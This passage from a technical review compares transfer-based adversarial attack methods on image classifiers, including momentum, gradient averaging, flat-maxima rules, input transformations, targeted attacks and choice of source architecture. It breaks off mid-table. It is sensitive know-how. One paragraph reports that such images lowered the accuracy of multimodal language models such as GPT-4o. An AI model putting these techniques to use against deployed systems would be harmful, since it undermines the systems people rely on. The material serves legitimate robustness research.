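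Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give this trade-off a theoretical form. They treat the source and target as draws from two distributions of networks. The risk of an altered image is its expected loss from the attacker's point of view, so a lower risk means a stronger attack. (This reverses the sign of the loss, which is why their title speaks of minima.) Their bound has the form

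$$\text{target risk} \;\le\; \text{measured source risk} + \text{sharpness penalty} + \text{source–target discrepancy}.$$

The first two terms come from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how far performance on a sample can differ from performance on new cases. It assumes that both come from the same distribution. A ResNet-50 source and a ViT target break this assumption even if both were trained on the same images, so Zheng and colleagues add a term for the discrepancy between the two distributions. Even a perfectly flat maximum can transfer badly if this discrepancy is large.

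The bound explains why flatness might help, but it offers an attacker little assurance in practice. Nobody can compute the discrepancy from a hidden target. The standard PAC-Bayes theorem also divides a term by $n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of networks in the sample, so it guarantees nothing when $n = 1$. And because the bound is an upper limit, an attack can lower it without lowering the actual risk.

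The experiments are encouraging but don't establish that flatness itself improves transfer. The two gradient rules with the highest averages in Wang and colleagues' benchmark both seek flat maxima, but GNP, which also seeks them, averages only 43.6%, compared with 38.3% for plain momentum. The two leading rules also use gradients from many nearby points, and averaging such gradients improves transfer in any case, as the comparisons with variance tuning showed. Their success could therefore come from the averaging, with flatness as a side effect.

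*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) plots the loss on Inception-v3 around images from several attacks and reports that its own attack, AFA, reaches flatter peaks and transfers better. The plots cover four randomly chosen images, and each is a two-dimensional slice through a space with well over 100,000 dimensions, so a peak that looks flat in a plot can be steep in other directions. The paper's success rates suggest that flatness on the source alone does not determine how well an attack transfers. RAP and PGN both seek flat maxima, but RAP does slightly better than PGN on a MobileNet (89.1% against 85.9%) and much worse on ViT-B/16 (23.7% against 50.7%).

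Researchers who favour flat maxima also warn against pursuing flatness alone. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* points out that the attack must still reach a high loss, and calls achieving both a significant challenge. The loss can also be flat where it is low. For example, if the source classifies the unaltered image with great confidence, its cross-entropy loss there is almost flat and close to zero.

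### Targeted attacks

The gap in success rates between source and target networks is widest when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the self-universality attack (SU) made ResNet-50 output the chosen label for all 1,000 images. The same images produced that label 6.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.9% on ViT. SU optimises the change on the whole image and a random crop of it together, while making the features the network extracts from both more similar.

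A targeted attack transfers only if the changes that favour the chosen label on the source network also favour it on the other network. The success rate doesn't measure partial progress, so an image that moves the chosen label from 900th place to second still counts as a failure. Gu and colleagues describe a measure that records the label's rank instead.

Until about 2020, most researchers thought that targeted transfer needed resource-intensive preparation, such as training a separate generator for each label. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argued that earlier tests of simple attacks had stopped too soon, typically after 20 steps or fewer. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones were still improving well past that point. Comparing attacks before they converge can be misleading, and a real attacker would have no reason to stop after 20 steps. They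 also found that random resizing and padding (DI) made a large difference alone, while momentum or smoothed gradients (TI) alone did little. Combining all three worked best.

They also replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss, the negative logit of the chosen label $t$. For cross-entropy, a step that lowers the loss follows

$$-\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x'), t) = (1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla_x z_t - \sum_{i \ne t} \frac{p_i}{1 - p_t}\,\nabla_x z_i\Big),$$

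and for the logit loss, $\mathcal{L} = -z_t$, it follows $\nabla_x z_t$. Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the advantage of the logit loss by the factor $1 - p_t$, which shrinks as the source becomes confident in the chosen label. The logit's own derivative stays the same, so the attack can keep improving on a source that it has already fooled.

The shrinking gradient is an incomplete explanation. A signed step ignores the length of the gradient, and the momentum rule, as they write it, divides each gradient by its L1 norm before adding it to the total. The factor $1 - p_t$ therefore cancels, except for rounding errors. It would matter in an implementation that adds up raw gradients, because the large early ones would outweigh the later ones. The sum in the brackets does not cancel. Cross-entropy also lowers the logits of the labels that compete with $t$ on the source, and a different network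 may have different competitors. The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner also lowers a competitor's logit, and its derivatives with respect to the logits do not shrink before its cut-off. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that it did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, which suggests that the competitors matter at least as much as the shrinking gradient.

*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) found that the success rate more than doubled between 20 and 300 steps for every pair of source and target networks it tested. It used the logit loss with DI, TI and momentum on the twelve pairs formed by four CNNs, and averaged the results over five runs. On the easiest pair, the success rate was 31.4% after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On the hardest, it rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. Extra steps on the source therefore do not necessarily make an attack more specific to it, at least when each step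 uses a differently resized copy of the image.

The table shows targeted results from Wang and colleagues' benchmark of 2026. The averages cover all its networks and defences, including the source.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0% | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 19.4% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 14.8% |
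| OPS | 84.4% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 37.7% |
| Everywhere | 99.8% | 64.2% | 44.5% | 23.0% | 54.7% | 41.3% |
| M3D (a trained generator) | 88.5% | 89.2% | 59.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% | 46.8% |
| L2T | 100.0% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 41.5% | 84.3% | 56.6% |

The first two rows show the same reversal as the opening. The logit loss fools the source much less often than SU does, but it fools each of the other four networks shown more often. Its rate on the source may be low because it raises the chosen label's logit without suppressing the others, so another label's logit can remain the highest.

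Both rows probably understate what these methods can do. The best result for the logit loss on any undefended network other than the source is 24.7%, far below the 71.8% that *Logit Margin Matters* reports for its easiest pair. SU also looked much stronger in the paper that introduced it, *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), which reports that adding SU improved every combination of methods it tested. That paper used SU together with DI, TI and momentum. Wang and colleagues use only momentum by default for attacks of these kinds, which leaves out DI, the technique that Zhao, Liu and Larson found most useful for targeted attacks. If that default applied here, it could explain most of the difference.

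L2T has the highest average, although its inventors designed it for untargeted attacks. It learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. Wang and colleagues' results show L2T equalling or beating Everywhere on all thirteen networks and defences, although they call Everywhere, which attacks many small regions of the image at once, the best method of its class. Among methods based on image transformations, the five adapted from untargeted attacks average 31.9%, and the four designed for a chosen label average 20.7%. These averages do not support Wang and colleagues' claim that attacks designed for a chosen label generally do better than adapted ones.

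On some networks, targeted L2T with 300 steps succeeds almost as often as untargeted L2T with ten. On Swin, the targeted version produces the chosen label for 84.3% of images, and the untargeted version causes some error on 86.4%. On ViT, the gap is more than 20 percentage points. It is still much harder to make adversarially trained networks output a chosen label. On the benchmark's adversarially trained network, L2T's success rate is 0.2%, and no other targeted attack exceeds 0.3% except OPS, which reaches 45.2% there but only 19.7% on VGG-16.

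## Which rules make a perturbation carry over to other networks?

At each step, I-FGSM uses only the gradient at the current image. Rules for transfer attacks add more gradients from the same source network, taken from earlier steps, at random points near the current image, or on altered copies of it, such as resized or shifted versions. Adding these gradients is meant to cancel the parts specific to the source network, which should differ from one gradient to another, and reinforce the parts that other networks share.

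### Momentum

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) keeps a running total of the gradients and steps along the sign of that total:

$$m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m_t)\big) .$$

The L1 norm, $\lVert g_t \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The decay factor μ sets how much earlier gradients count. With μ = 0 the rule is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient keeps its full weight.

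The table shows two steps with μ = 1 for the image with three pixel values. The first gradient is $(0.5, -0.1, 0.02)$, as before, and the second is $(0.4, 0.05, -0.05)$.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient, divided by its L1 norm (0.62) | 0.806 | −0.161 | 0.032 |
| First step | Up | Down | Up |
| Second gradient, divided by its L1 norm (0.5) | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Running total | 1.606 | −0.061 | −0.068 |
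| Second step | Up | Down | Down |

I-FGSM would follow only the second gradient and raise value 2 back to where it started. Momentum lowers it again because the first gradient was stronger there. Value 3 reverses direction under both rules, since its first derivative was too small to outweigh the second. With steps of 1.6/255, the total change after two steps is $(3.2, -3.2, 0)/255$ for momentum and $(3.2, 0, 0)/255$ for I-FGSM. With a smaller μ of 0.5, the accumulated gradient for value 2 would be 0.019, so momentum would raise it too.

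Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm gives every step the same total weight. Without this division, late gradients would dominate an untargeted attack, because the cross-entropy gradient grows as the source becomes less confident in the correct label.

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum gains 10.6 points over I-FGSM without extra gradients. Some of this gain probably comes from a larger change to the image. Zhao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio of their altered images, which depends only on the mean squared change. Their figures correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 10.0/255 per pixel value for PGD and 14.6/255 for momentum, although both attacks had a cap of 16/255. The L2 length of momentum's change is therefore about 45% greater. To first order, this would raise the gain on the target by 45% even if the direction were no better.

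### Looking ahead

Two variants take the gradient at a point slightly further along the attack's path instead of at the current image. The Nesterov version (NI-FGSM) looks ahead along the running total, and PI-FGSM looks ahead along the last gradient only:

$$\text{NI: gradient at } x'_t + \alpha\mu\, m_{t-1}, \qquad \text{PI: gradient at } x'_t + \alpha\, g_{t-1} .$$

PI-FGSM here means the look-ahead attack, not the patch-wise attack with the same abbreviation. If momentum is about to carry the image past a peak in the loss, the gradient at the look-ahead point already points back toward the peak.

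Zhao and colleagues found that looking ahead clearly helped attacks from ResNet-50 transfer to CNNs. The success rate on Inception-v3 was 55.8% with plain momentum, 60.4% with NI and 66.0% with PI. On ViT, the three success rates were within about two points of each other. The look-ahead attacks also changed the images less than plain momentum did, by about 12.7/255, so their advantage must come from a better direction. Success fell as Zhao and colleagues increased the number of past gradients that determine the look-ahead point from 1 to 100.

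Li and colleagues found almost no difference between momentum, NI and PI. Averaged over their ten source networks, the targets' remaining accuracy was 87.64% with momentum, 87.79% with NI and 87.64% with PI, compared with 91.58% with I-FGSM.

The way the code scales gradients may contribute to this disagreement. After nine steps, the L1 norm of the running total is at most 9, spread over 150,528 pixel values. If the look-ahead uses this total as the formula gives it, it moves the average pixel value by less than a ten-thousandth of a step. The look-ahead therefore matters only if the code scales gradients differently, for example by dividing by the average absolute entry instead of the sum. Scaling doesn't affect plain momentum, because each step uses only the sign of the running total.

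### Why more momentum steps do not help

Momentum attacks peak early, within about ten steps, against other targets as well as CNNs. Zhao and colleagues saw this with a ViT target and with PubDef, a defence trained against transfer attacks. They also saw it in targeted attacks with MI and NI, whose success rates stayed below 3%, while PI eventually reached 9.4%. An attacker who can compute 200 gradients therefore has little reason to use them for 200 momentum steps.

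Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* that gradients computed near the unaltered image transfer better than later ones because the later ones increasingly fit the source network. To test this, they ran extra rounds near the unaltered image on Inception-v3, accumulated the gradients as momentum, and started the attack with that momentum. One extra round raised the success rate significantly. The gain was large after five rounds and then levelled off.

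GI-FGSM follows a similar idea, using a few large steps to set the initial momentum. It averages 44.7% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 6.4 points above ordinary momentum. But neither result proves that early gradients point in a better direction for other networks, because an attack that starts with accumulated momentum also reverses fewer pixel values and so makes a larger change.

Taking larger steps is a poor substitute. When Guo and colleagues doubled the step size, the success rate rose slightly on ordinary networks but fell by 5.2 to 9.3 points on adversarially trained ones.

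### Averaging over nearby points

A different use for extra gradients is to compute several at each step, at random points around the current image, and average them:

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'_t + \xi_i),\, y\big),$$

where each $\xi_i$ is random noise. With many points, $\bar g_t$ approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss, in which the average over a small neighbourhood replaces the loss at each point.

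Suppose the source's loss rises by $u + 0.03\sin(100u)$ when one pixel value changes by $u$, while the target's loss rises by just $u$. The source's derivative is $1 + 3\cos(100u)$. At $u$ = 8/255 this is about −2, so I-FGSM would lower the pixel value, which reduces the target's loss. The ripple repeats about every 16/255, so its average over the range from 8/255 below to 8/255 above any point is almost zero. The source's gradient at one random point in this range is positive, as the target's always is, about 61% of the time, and the average of 20 such gradients is positive about 98% of the time. Averaging cannot remove a ripple much wider than the sampled range, but too wide a range would blur features that the target shares.

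Variance tuning uses the same nearby gradients less directly. It adds a correction from the previous step to the current gradient:

$$g_t + \Big(\bar g_{t-1} - g_{t-1}\Big) .$$

Guo and colleagues give the version that uses the previous step's correction. Wang and colleagues print a formula that uses the current step's correction, which would cancel $g_t$ and leave plain averaging. With the previous step's correction, a difference between two single gradients, $g_t - g_{t-1}$, stays in the result. This difference can bring back some of the ripple that averaging removes, which may be why plain averaging works at least as well.

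Li and colleagues compared plain averaging with variance tuning, which takes 20 backward passes per step, and with two other methods, using equal compute in each comparison. For IR, which penalises interactions between parts of the perturbation, the baseline averaged over copies with random patches of the perturbation removed. For TAIG, which uses integrated gradients, it averaged over scaled and noisy copies. Each of the three baselines reduced the targets' average accuracy more than the method it was compared with, under both the L∞ and the L2 budget.

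### Looking for flat regions

Some rules deliberately steer the image towards regions where the loss is both high and flat, because the target's peaks may lie slightly away from the source's. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) maximises the lowest loss within a small distance of the image:

$$\max_{x'}\; \min_{\lVert n \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x' + n),\, y\big) .$$

At each step of RAP, the attacker first searches for the nearby change $n$ that lowers the loss most, then takes the gradient there. RAP averages 53.6% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That figure may understate RAP's performance, because the benchmark uses its standard ten steps, and Guo and colleagues note that RAP needs more steps than other rules to reach its best results.

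PGN penalises the length of the gradient, so it maximises $\mathcal{L} - \lambda \lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert_2$. If $g(x')$ is the input gradient at $x'$, $u$ is that gradient scaled to length 1, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, the gradient of this new objective is $g(x') - \lambda H u$. The full matrix would have more than 22 billion entries, but PGN needs only the product $Hu$, which it can estimate from two gradients a short distance $r$ apart:

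$$Hu \approx \frac{g(x') - g(x' - ru)}{r}, \qquad g(x') - \lambda Hu \approx \Big(1 - \frac{\lambda}{r}\Big)\, g(x') + \frac{\lambda}{r}\, g(x' - ru) .$$

The attack therefore follows a weighted average of the gradient at the point and the gradient at a second point slightly downhill. When λ = r, it uses only the second gradient and resembles RAP with a single search step.

A gradient penalty at one point can't distinguish a flat peak from a sharp one, because the gradient is zero at the top of both. In the earlier example with peaks $5 - 4d^2$ and $4 - d^2$, the slopes differ only away from the top. At a distance of 0.1, the slope is 0.8 on the sharp peak and 0.2 on the flat one. PGN therefore samples random points around the image and averages the results, which takes two gradients per point. This may be why PGN does so much better than GNP, which penalises the gradient only at the current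 image.

Results for the gradient relevance attack (GRA) suggest that much of PGN's success comes from averaging nearby gradients. GRA also averages them but has no explicit penalty for steepness. Instead, it takes smaller steps for pixel values whose update direction keeps changing. Its average success rate is 67.9%, compared with 70.6% for PGN.

MEF has the highest average among the gradient methods in this benchmark, at 77.5%. Like RAP, it solves a max-min problem, but it estimates the worst case from sampled neighbourhoods. To save computation, it reuses gradients from the outer maximisation in the inner search.

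### Gradients on altered copies

Besides adding noise, the attacker can resize, shift or rearrange the image and compute the gradient on the altered copy. The backward pass continues through the alteration to the original pixel values. If the alteration reorders blocks of the image, for example, the backward pass returns each block's gradient to that block's original position.

These are the main alterations, with the average success rates that Wang and colleagues report when they combine each with momentum:

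| Rule | Altered copy | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | None | 38.3% |
| Translation (TI) | The image shifted by a few pixels, or a smoothed gradient in place of the copies | 38.8% |
| Scaling (SI) | $\gamma_i x'$, the image with all values multiplied by a factor such as 1/2 or 1/4 | 47.9% |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | With probability $p$, the image randomly resized and padded; otherwise the image itself | 49.6% |
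| Admix | $\gamma_i(x' + \eta x'')$, where $x''$ is an image from another class | 56.6% |
| Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) | The image cut into blocks, which are shuffled and rotated | 74.0% |
| OPS | Transformation operators combined with random perturbations | 91.2% |

In Admix, a small η keeps the added image faint, so the copy still mainly shows the original object. The attacker also keeps the original label $y$ when computing the loss. This would work less well if the alterations hid the object, because the gradient would then be computed for a different picture.

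Altering parts of the image separately seems to work better than altering the whole image in one way. Besides BSR, the structure-invariant attack (SIA) applies a different transformation to each block and averages 71.1%, and DeCoWA, which warps the image elastically, averages 74.4%. But MaskBlock, which hides one block at a time and accumulates the gradients, averages only 41.8%.

### The published ranking

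The rules that Wang and colleagues compare use very different numbers of gradients, so their ranking is less clear than it looks. The reported average also covers 13 networks and defences, including the source network, ResNet-50, so the last column recalculates it without the source.

| Rule | Gradients per step | VGG-16 | ViT | Average, all 13 | Average without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
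| I-FGSM | 1 | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Momentum (MI) | 1 | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| DI | 1 | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| Variance tuning (VMI) | About 20 | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN | 2 per sampled point | 88.7% | 50.1% | 70.6% | 68.2% |
| BSR | Several | 96.8% | 54.3% | 74.0% | 71.9% |
| MEF | Several | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% | 75.7% |
| OPS | Several | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% | 90.4% |

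Leaving out the source keeps these eight rules in the same order but widens the gap between the weakest and the strongest, because nearly every rule fools the source and the weak ones gain most from including it. In targeted attacks, including the source can reverse a ranking. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, again with ResNet-50 as the source, reports average success rates of 10.9% for momentum and 6.8% for PGN over nine networks. Momentum is ahead only because it succeeds on 98.1% of images on the source. On the other eight networks it averages 0.03%, compared with 1.5% for PGN.

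The tables in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues do not list how many gradients each attack computes per step, so readers cannot tell from the success rates alone whether a rule uses its gradients well or just computes more of them. The settings for each attack are in the published code.

Wang and colleagues cite AI-FGTM as a sign of unfair comparisons in the field, because it appeared after variance tuning but does not outperform it. But this comparison is also unfair, because variance tuning computes about 20 gradients per step and AI-FGTM computes one.

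### The ranking at equal cost

When Zhao and colleagues gave competing rules the same number of altered copies, DI overtook variance tuning in the attacks from Inception-v3 on ResNet-50. All the input-augmentation rules they tested improved with more copies, so testing a new method with many copies and an older one with a single copy can make the weaker rule look stronger.

Their main comparison uses ResNet-50 as the source and runs 50 steps with five copies per step. PGD, the baseline, computes one gradient per step. The first column of numbers again gives the root-mean-square change, converted from their signal-to-noise ratios.

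| Rule | Typical change | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0/255 | 79.6% | 72.7% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| DI | 10.2/255 | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI | 10.3/255 | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| Variance tuning | 11.0/255 | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| SI | 10.5/255 | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| Admix | 10.4/255 | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

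DI, the oldest of the five, performs best on every target. It changes the image by almost the same amount as PGD, so its advantage comes from the direction of the change, whereas momentum also benefits from a larger change. Variance tuning does better than TI on both Inception-v3 and ViT, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that DI and TI consistently perform best.

Admix ranks last here but ahead of DI in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The number of copies is the most likely reason, because Admix averages over several scales and several added images by default, while DI uses one copy. Wang and colleagues also add momentum to both, but this probably matters less, because Zhao and colleagues found that adding a technique from another class left the order within a class largely unchanged.

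They explain their ranking by input diversity, which they measure as the average change in the source network's highest logit when the network receives an altered copy of the input. The value is 0.23 for DI, 0.0017 for TI, 0.00039 for SI, 0.000091 for variance tuning and −0.035 for Admix. These values match the ranking of the best and worst rules but not of those between them, since variance tuning has lower diversity than SI but beats it on all four targets. The measure can also miss variety, because increases in the logit on some copies cancel decreases on others.

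The results from Wang and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether extra copies help. The diversity ensemble method (DEM) averages gradients over several copies similar to DI's, with different resizing factors, and reaches 68.1%, 18.5 points more than DI and 15.4 more than variance tuning. But SI and MaskBlock also use several copies and do worse than DI does with one. Extra copies help only if their alterations change the parts of the gradient that do not transfer.

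Li and colleagues controlled the cost in the opposite way, by allowing every rule one backward pass per step. This is how accurate the targets remained, averaged over the ten sources, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps:

| Rule | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 91.84% |
| I-FGSM | 91.58% |
| I-FGSM with random noise | 89.32% |
| I-FGSM with scaling (SI) | 88.26% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 87.64% |
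| PGD with momentum | 87.38% |

All these differences are small, partly because the budget is half that of the other benchmarks. Momentum is the most useful single addition in this table, but running 100 steps may have hurt it, since it tends to peak after about ten. A random start makes little difference, and without momentum it is slightly harmful. Combining several alterations in one copy lowers accuracy much further for the same number of gradients.

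### Two versions of translation

TI does well in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues but improves on momentum by only half a point in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The two studies appear to have tested different attacks. Zhao and colleagues describe TI as translating the input and use five copies. Wang and colleagues describe it as smoothing a single gradient with a Gaussian kernel, which is a faster approximation of translating the input.

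The approximation can be poor. Let $S_s$ shift an image by $s$ pixels and let $g(x)$ be the input gradient at image $x$. Averaging over shifted copies with weights $w_s$ gives

$$\sum_s w_s\, S_{-s}\, g(S_s x) ,$$

because the backward pass moves each gradient back by the same distance. If the gradient stays where it is when the image shifts, then $g(S_s x) \approx g(x)$ and the sum becomes a smoothed version of $g(x)$. But if the gradient moves with the image, shifting it back restores the original gradient and there is no smoothing. A network that recognises an object in any position should be closer to the second case. Shifted copies can therefore keep fine detail that a kernel would blur.

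The results fit this account. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding TI to momentum lowers the average success rate on the seven ordinary targets from 34.3% to 31.1%, but raises it against the five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. Most of the gain comes from DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification. The success rate against DiffPure rises from 13.3% to 32.3%.

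Zhao and colleagues observe that DiffPure works well against fine-grained perturbations but poorly against smooth ones, the kind a Gaussian kernel produces. But their own version of TI succeeds against DiffPure on only 16.1% of images, the same as DI and not much more than PGD's 13.1%.

Li and colleagues found that shifted copies work better. This is the most direct evidence that the version matters, because the other two studies also differ from each other in the number of copies and steps. An attacker facing a defence like DiffPure might still prefer smoothing.

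### Where to take the gradients

At a fixed cost, the choice of nearby points can matter as much as the choice between whole classes of rules. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) starts from random sampling with momentum and changes only where the points lie. Ordinary sampling adds noise of either sign to each pixel value. Gradient-guided sampling (GGS) keeps the random size of the noise but takes its sign from the gradient at the previous sampled point:

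$$\hat x_i = x'_t + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1}), \qquad p_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\zeta, \zeta),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The attack computes 20 such gradients, one after another, and adds them up before each of its ten steps. The range ζ is 2ε, so many of the sampled points lie outside the perturbation budget. This is allowed because only the final image has to stay within it.

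A third version takes the sign from the sum of all the gradients sampled so far in the same step. The paper compares the three with ResNet-50 as the source:

| Sign of the noise | ResNet-50 (the source) | Eight other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Sum of earlier gradients | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Previous gradient | 99.3% | 79.9% |

The sum probably does worst because it soon settles on one direction, so the later points lie close together and have similar gradients. Measurements of the cosine between each gradient and the average support this. When Zhao and colleagues varied the look-ahead point of a momentum attack, the last gradient alone also worked better than a long history of gradients. Random sampling does much better than variance tuning, which averages 48.1% on the same eight networks.

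With the source included, GGS averages 82.1% and PGN 76.5%. GGS also leads by about six points when the source is Inception-v3 and eight when it is ViT. The GGS paper attributes this lead to peaks that are both flat and high. But PGN takes extra gradients downhill from its sampled points, while GGS samples mostly uphill, so neither direction can be essential to a successful attack. Using GGS to choose PGN's sampling points raises PGN's average to 83.2%.

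The order of the rules changes little when the targets are multimodal language models. The same paper reports a test in which five such models, including GPT-4o, classified images crafted on three source networks together. Their average accuracy was 79.2% on the unaltered images and fell to 74.7% with momentum, 70.0% with variance tuning, 56.8% with PGN and 47.5% with GGS.

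## Which architecture makes the best source network?

Most of the evidence on gradient rules comes from attacks crafted on ResNet-50, so this evidence shows little about whether ResNet-50 is a good source network. Researchers test that by keeping the rule fixed and crafting the images on several architectures in turn.

### Early comparisons of CNNs

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) describe *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* as the first extensive study of transfer between large networks on a large dataset. Untargeted attacks transferred easily, but targeted attacks made with the methods of the time almost never produced the chosen label on another network.

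Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet CNNs from seven families. They used each network as the source for attacks on the other 17, which gives 306 pairs. Untargeted I-FGSM examples made on one ResNet almost always fooled ResNets of other depths, and the same was true within the DenseNet and VGG families. Examples from most sources were much less successful against other families.

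The exceptions were VGG-16 and VGG-19. Whichever attack Su and colleagues used, images crafted on these two networks transferred much better than images from other sources. Transfer did not always work equally well in both directions. Attacks transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2 but not from Inception-v2 to VGG-16. Su and colleagues suggest that VGG works well because it is a plain stack of convolutions, which all the other designs build on. They recommend it as a starting point for transfer attacks.

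Later results don't support this advice. *Season*, the 2026 paper by Wang, Gao and Xu, includes a comparison of five CNN sources at a budget of 16/255, with success rates averaged over eight targets:

| Source | Momentum | DI |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 67.7% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 60.5% | 77.4% |
| VGG-19 | 55.7% | 68.4% |
| GoogLeNet | 55.6% | 71.1% |

VGG-19 is among the weakest sources here, even though it is also one of the eight targets, which probably raises its average. (The same applies to every other source except ResNet-50, which has a close relative among the targets, ResNet-101.)

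The perturbation budget may explain part of the disagreement. Su and colleagues show I-FGSM results for budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, where 16/255 is about 0.06. They also tested no transformers as targets and used a revised version of the original ResNet design.

### Between CNNs and transformers

Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested transfer between three groups of networks: vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). BiT models are ResNets that first train on a much larger image collection, as the transformers in the study also do. For each pair, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both networks classify correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and momentum, and reported the highest of the three success rates. These are some of their ImageNet results at a budget of about 16/255,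 with sources in the rows and targets in the columns:

| Source | ViT-B | ViT-L | BiT-50 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | – | 89.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L | 90.9% | – | 40.0% | 43.7% | 40.8% |
| BiT-50 | 9.8% | 8.4% | – | 24.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.8% | 18.8% | 55.3% | – | 86.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.9% | 22.1% | 54.1% | 89.4% | – |

Transfer is strong within the ViT and ResNet groups and weak between them. It is also lopsided. ViT-B fools ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, but ResNet-50 fools ViT-B on only 23.8%. (One passage of the paper swaps the rows and columns, but the examples in its text match the reading given here.)

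The direction of the asymmetry can differ between datasets. Mahmood and colleagues also paired four transformers, one of them a hybrid with a ResNet, with two small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Transfer from the transformer was stronger than transfer from the ResNet in all eight pairs on CIFAR-10 and weaker in all eight on CIFAR-100. For example, attacks made on ViT-B with 16-pixel patches fooled ResNet-56 on 13.9% of CIFAR-10 images, while attacks made on ResNet-56 fooled ViT-B on 9.0%. On CIFAR-100, the two figures were 9.0% and 22.2%. The architectures were the same on both datasets, so the data or the training must have made the difference.

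### The same attack from two sources

Li and colleagues compare the two directions in more detail. They crafted images on ResNet-50 and on ViT-B with the same attack, which combines SGM with their five-technique rule (random noise, dropped patches of the perturbation, DI, TI and look-ahead momentum). The table shows each target's remaining accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

| Target | Crafted on ResNet-50 | Crafted on ViT-B |
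|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 30.0% |
| VGG-19 | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Inception-v3 | 7.9% | 36.4% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.4% | 37.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.5% | 33.7% |
| ViT-B | 48.3% | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.6% | 28.8% |
| BEiT-B | 36.8% | 15.6% |
| Swin-B | 47.7% | 23.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.7% | 25.9% |
| Average | 32.0% | 28.8% |

The four transformers keep between 36.8% and 48.3% accuracy against adversarial images from ResNet-50, while the five CNNs keep between 28.3% and 37.2% against those from ViT-B. SGM seems to help both sources about equally, since adding it to the five-technique rule lowers average accuracy by about four points for each.

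Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial images transfer more easily from transformers to CNNs than from CNNs to transformers. ResNet-50 is still a better source than ViT-B against all four CNNs that both attack, while ViT-B is better against the three transformers and MLP-Mixer. ViT-B is better on average because its attacks weaken less outside its own family. Its images leave CNNs with about 11 points more accuracy than they leave other transformers, while ResNet-50's images leave transformers with 28 points more accuracy than CNNs.

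Much of that 28-point gap comes from two old networks, VGG-19 and Inception-v3. Attacks made with ResNet-50 do far worse on EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt, which are CNNs from the 2020s. ConvNeXt keeps 28.5% accuracy, which is closer to BEiT's 36.8% than to VGG-19's 2.7%. An attack's success may therefore depend partly on how old the target network is, and not only on whether it uses convolution or attention.

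The full ranking of Li and colleagues' ten sources, with the five-technique rule alone, supports the same conclusion. In the first two columns of numbers, the targets are the nine other networks, so they differ slightly from row to row. In the last column, the targets are the same 15 additional networks for every source: seven CNNs and eight transformers, many of them large.

| Source | Nine others, 8/255 | Nine others, 16/255 | 15 additional networks, 8/255 |
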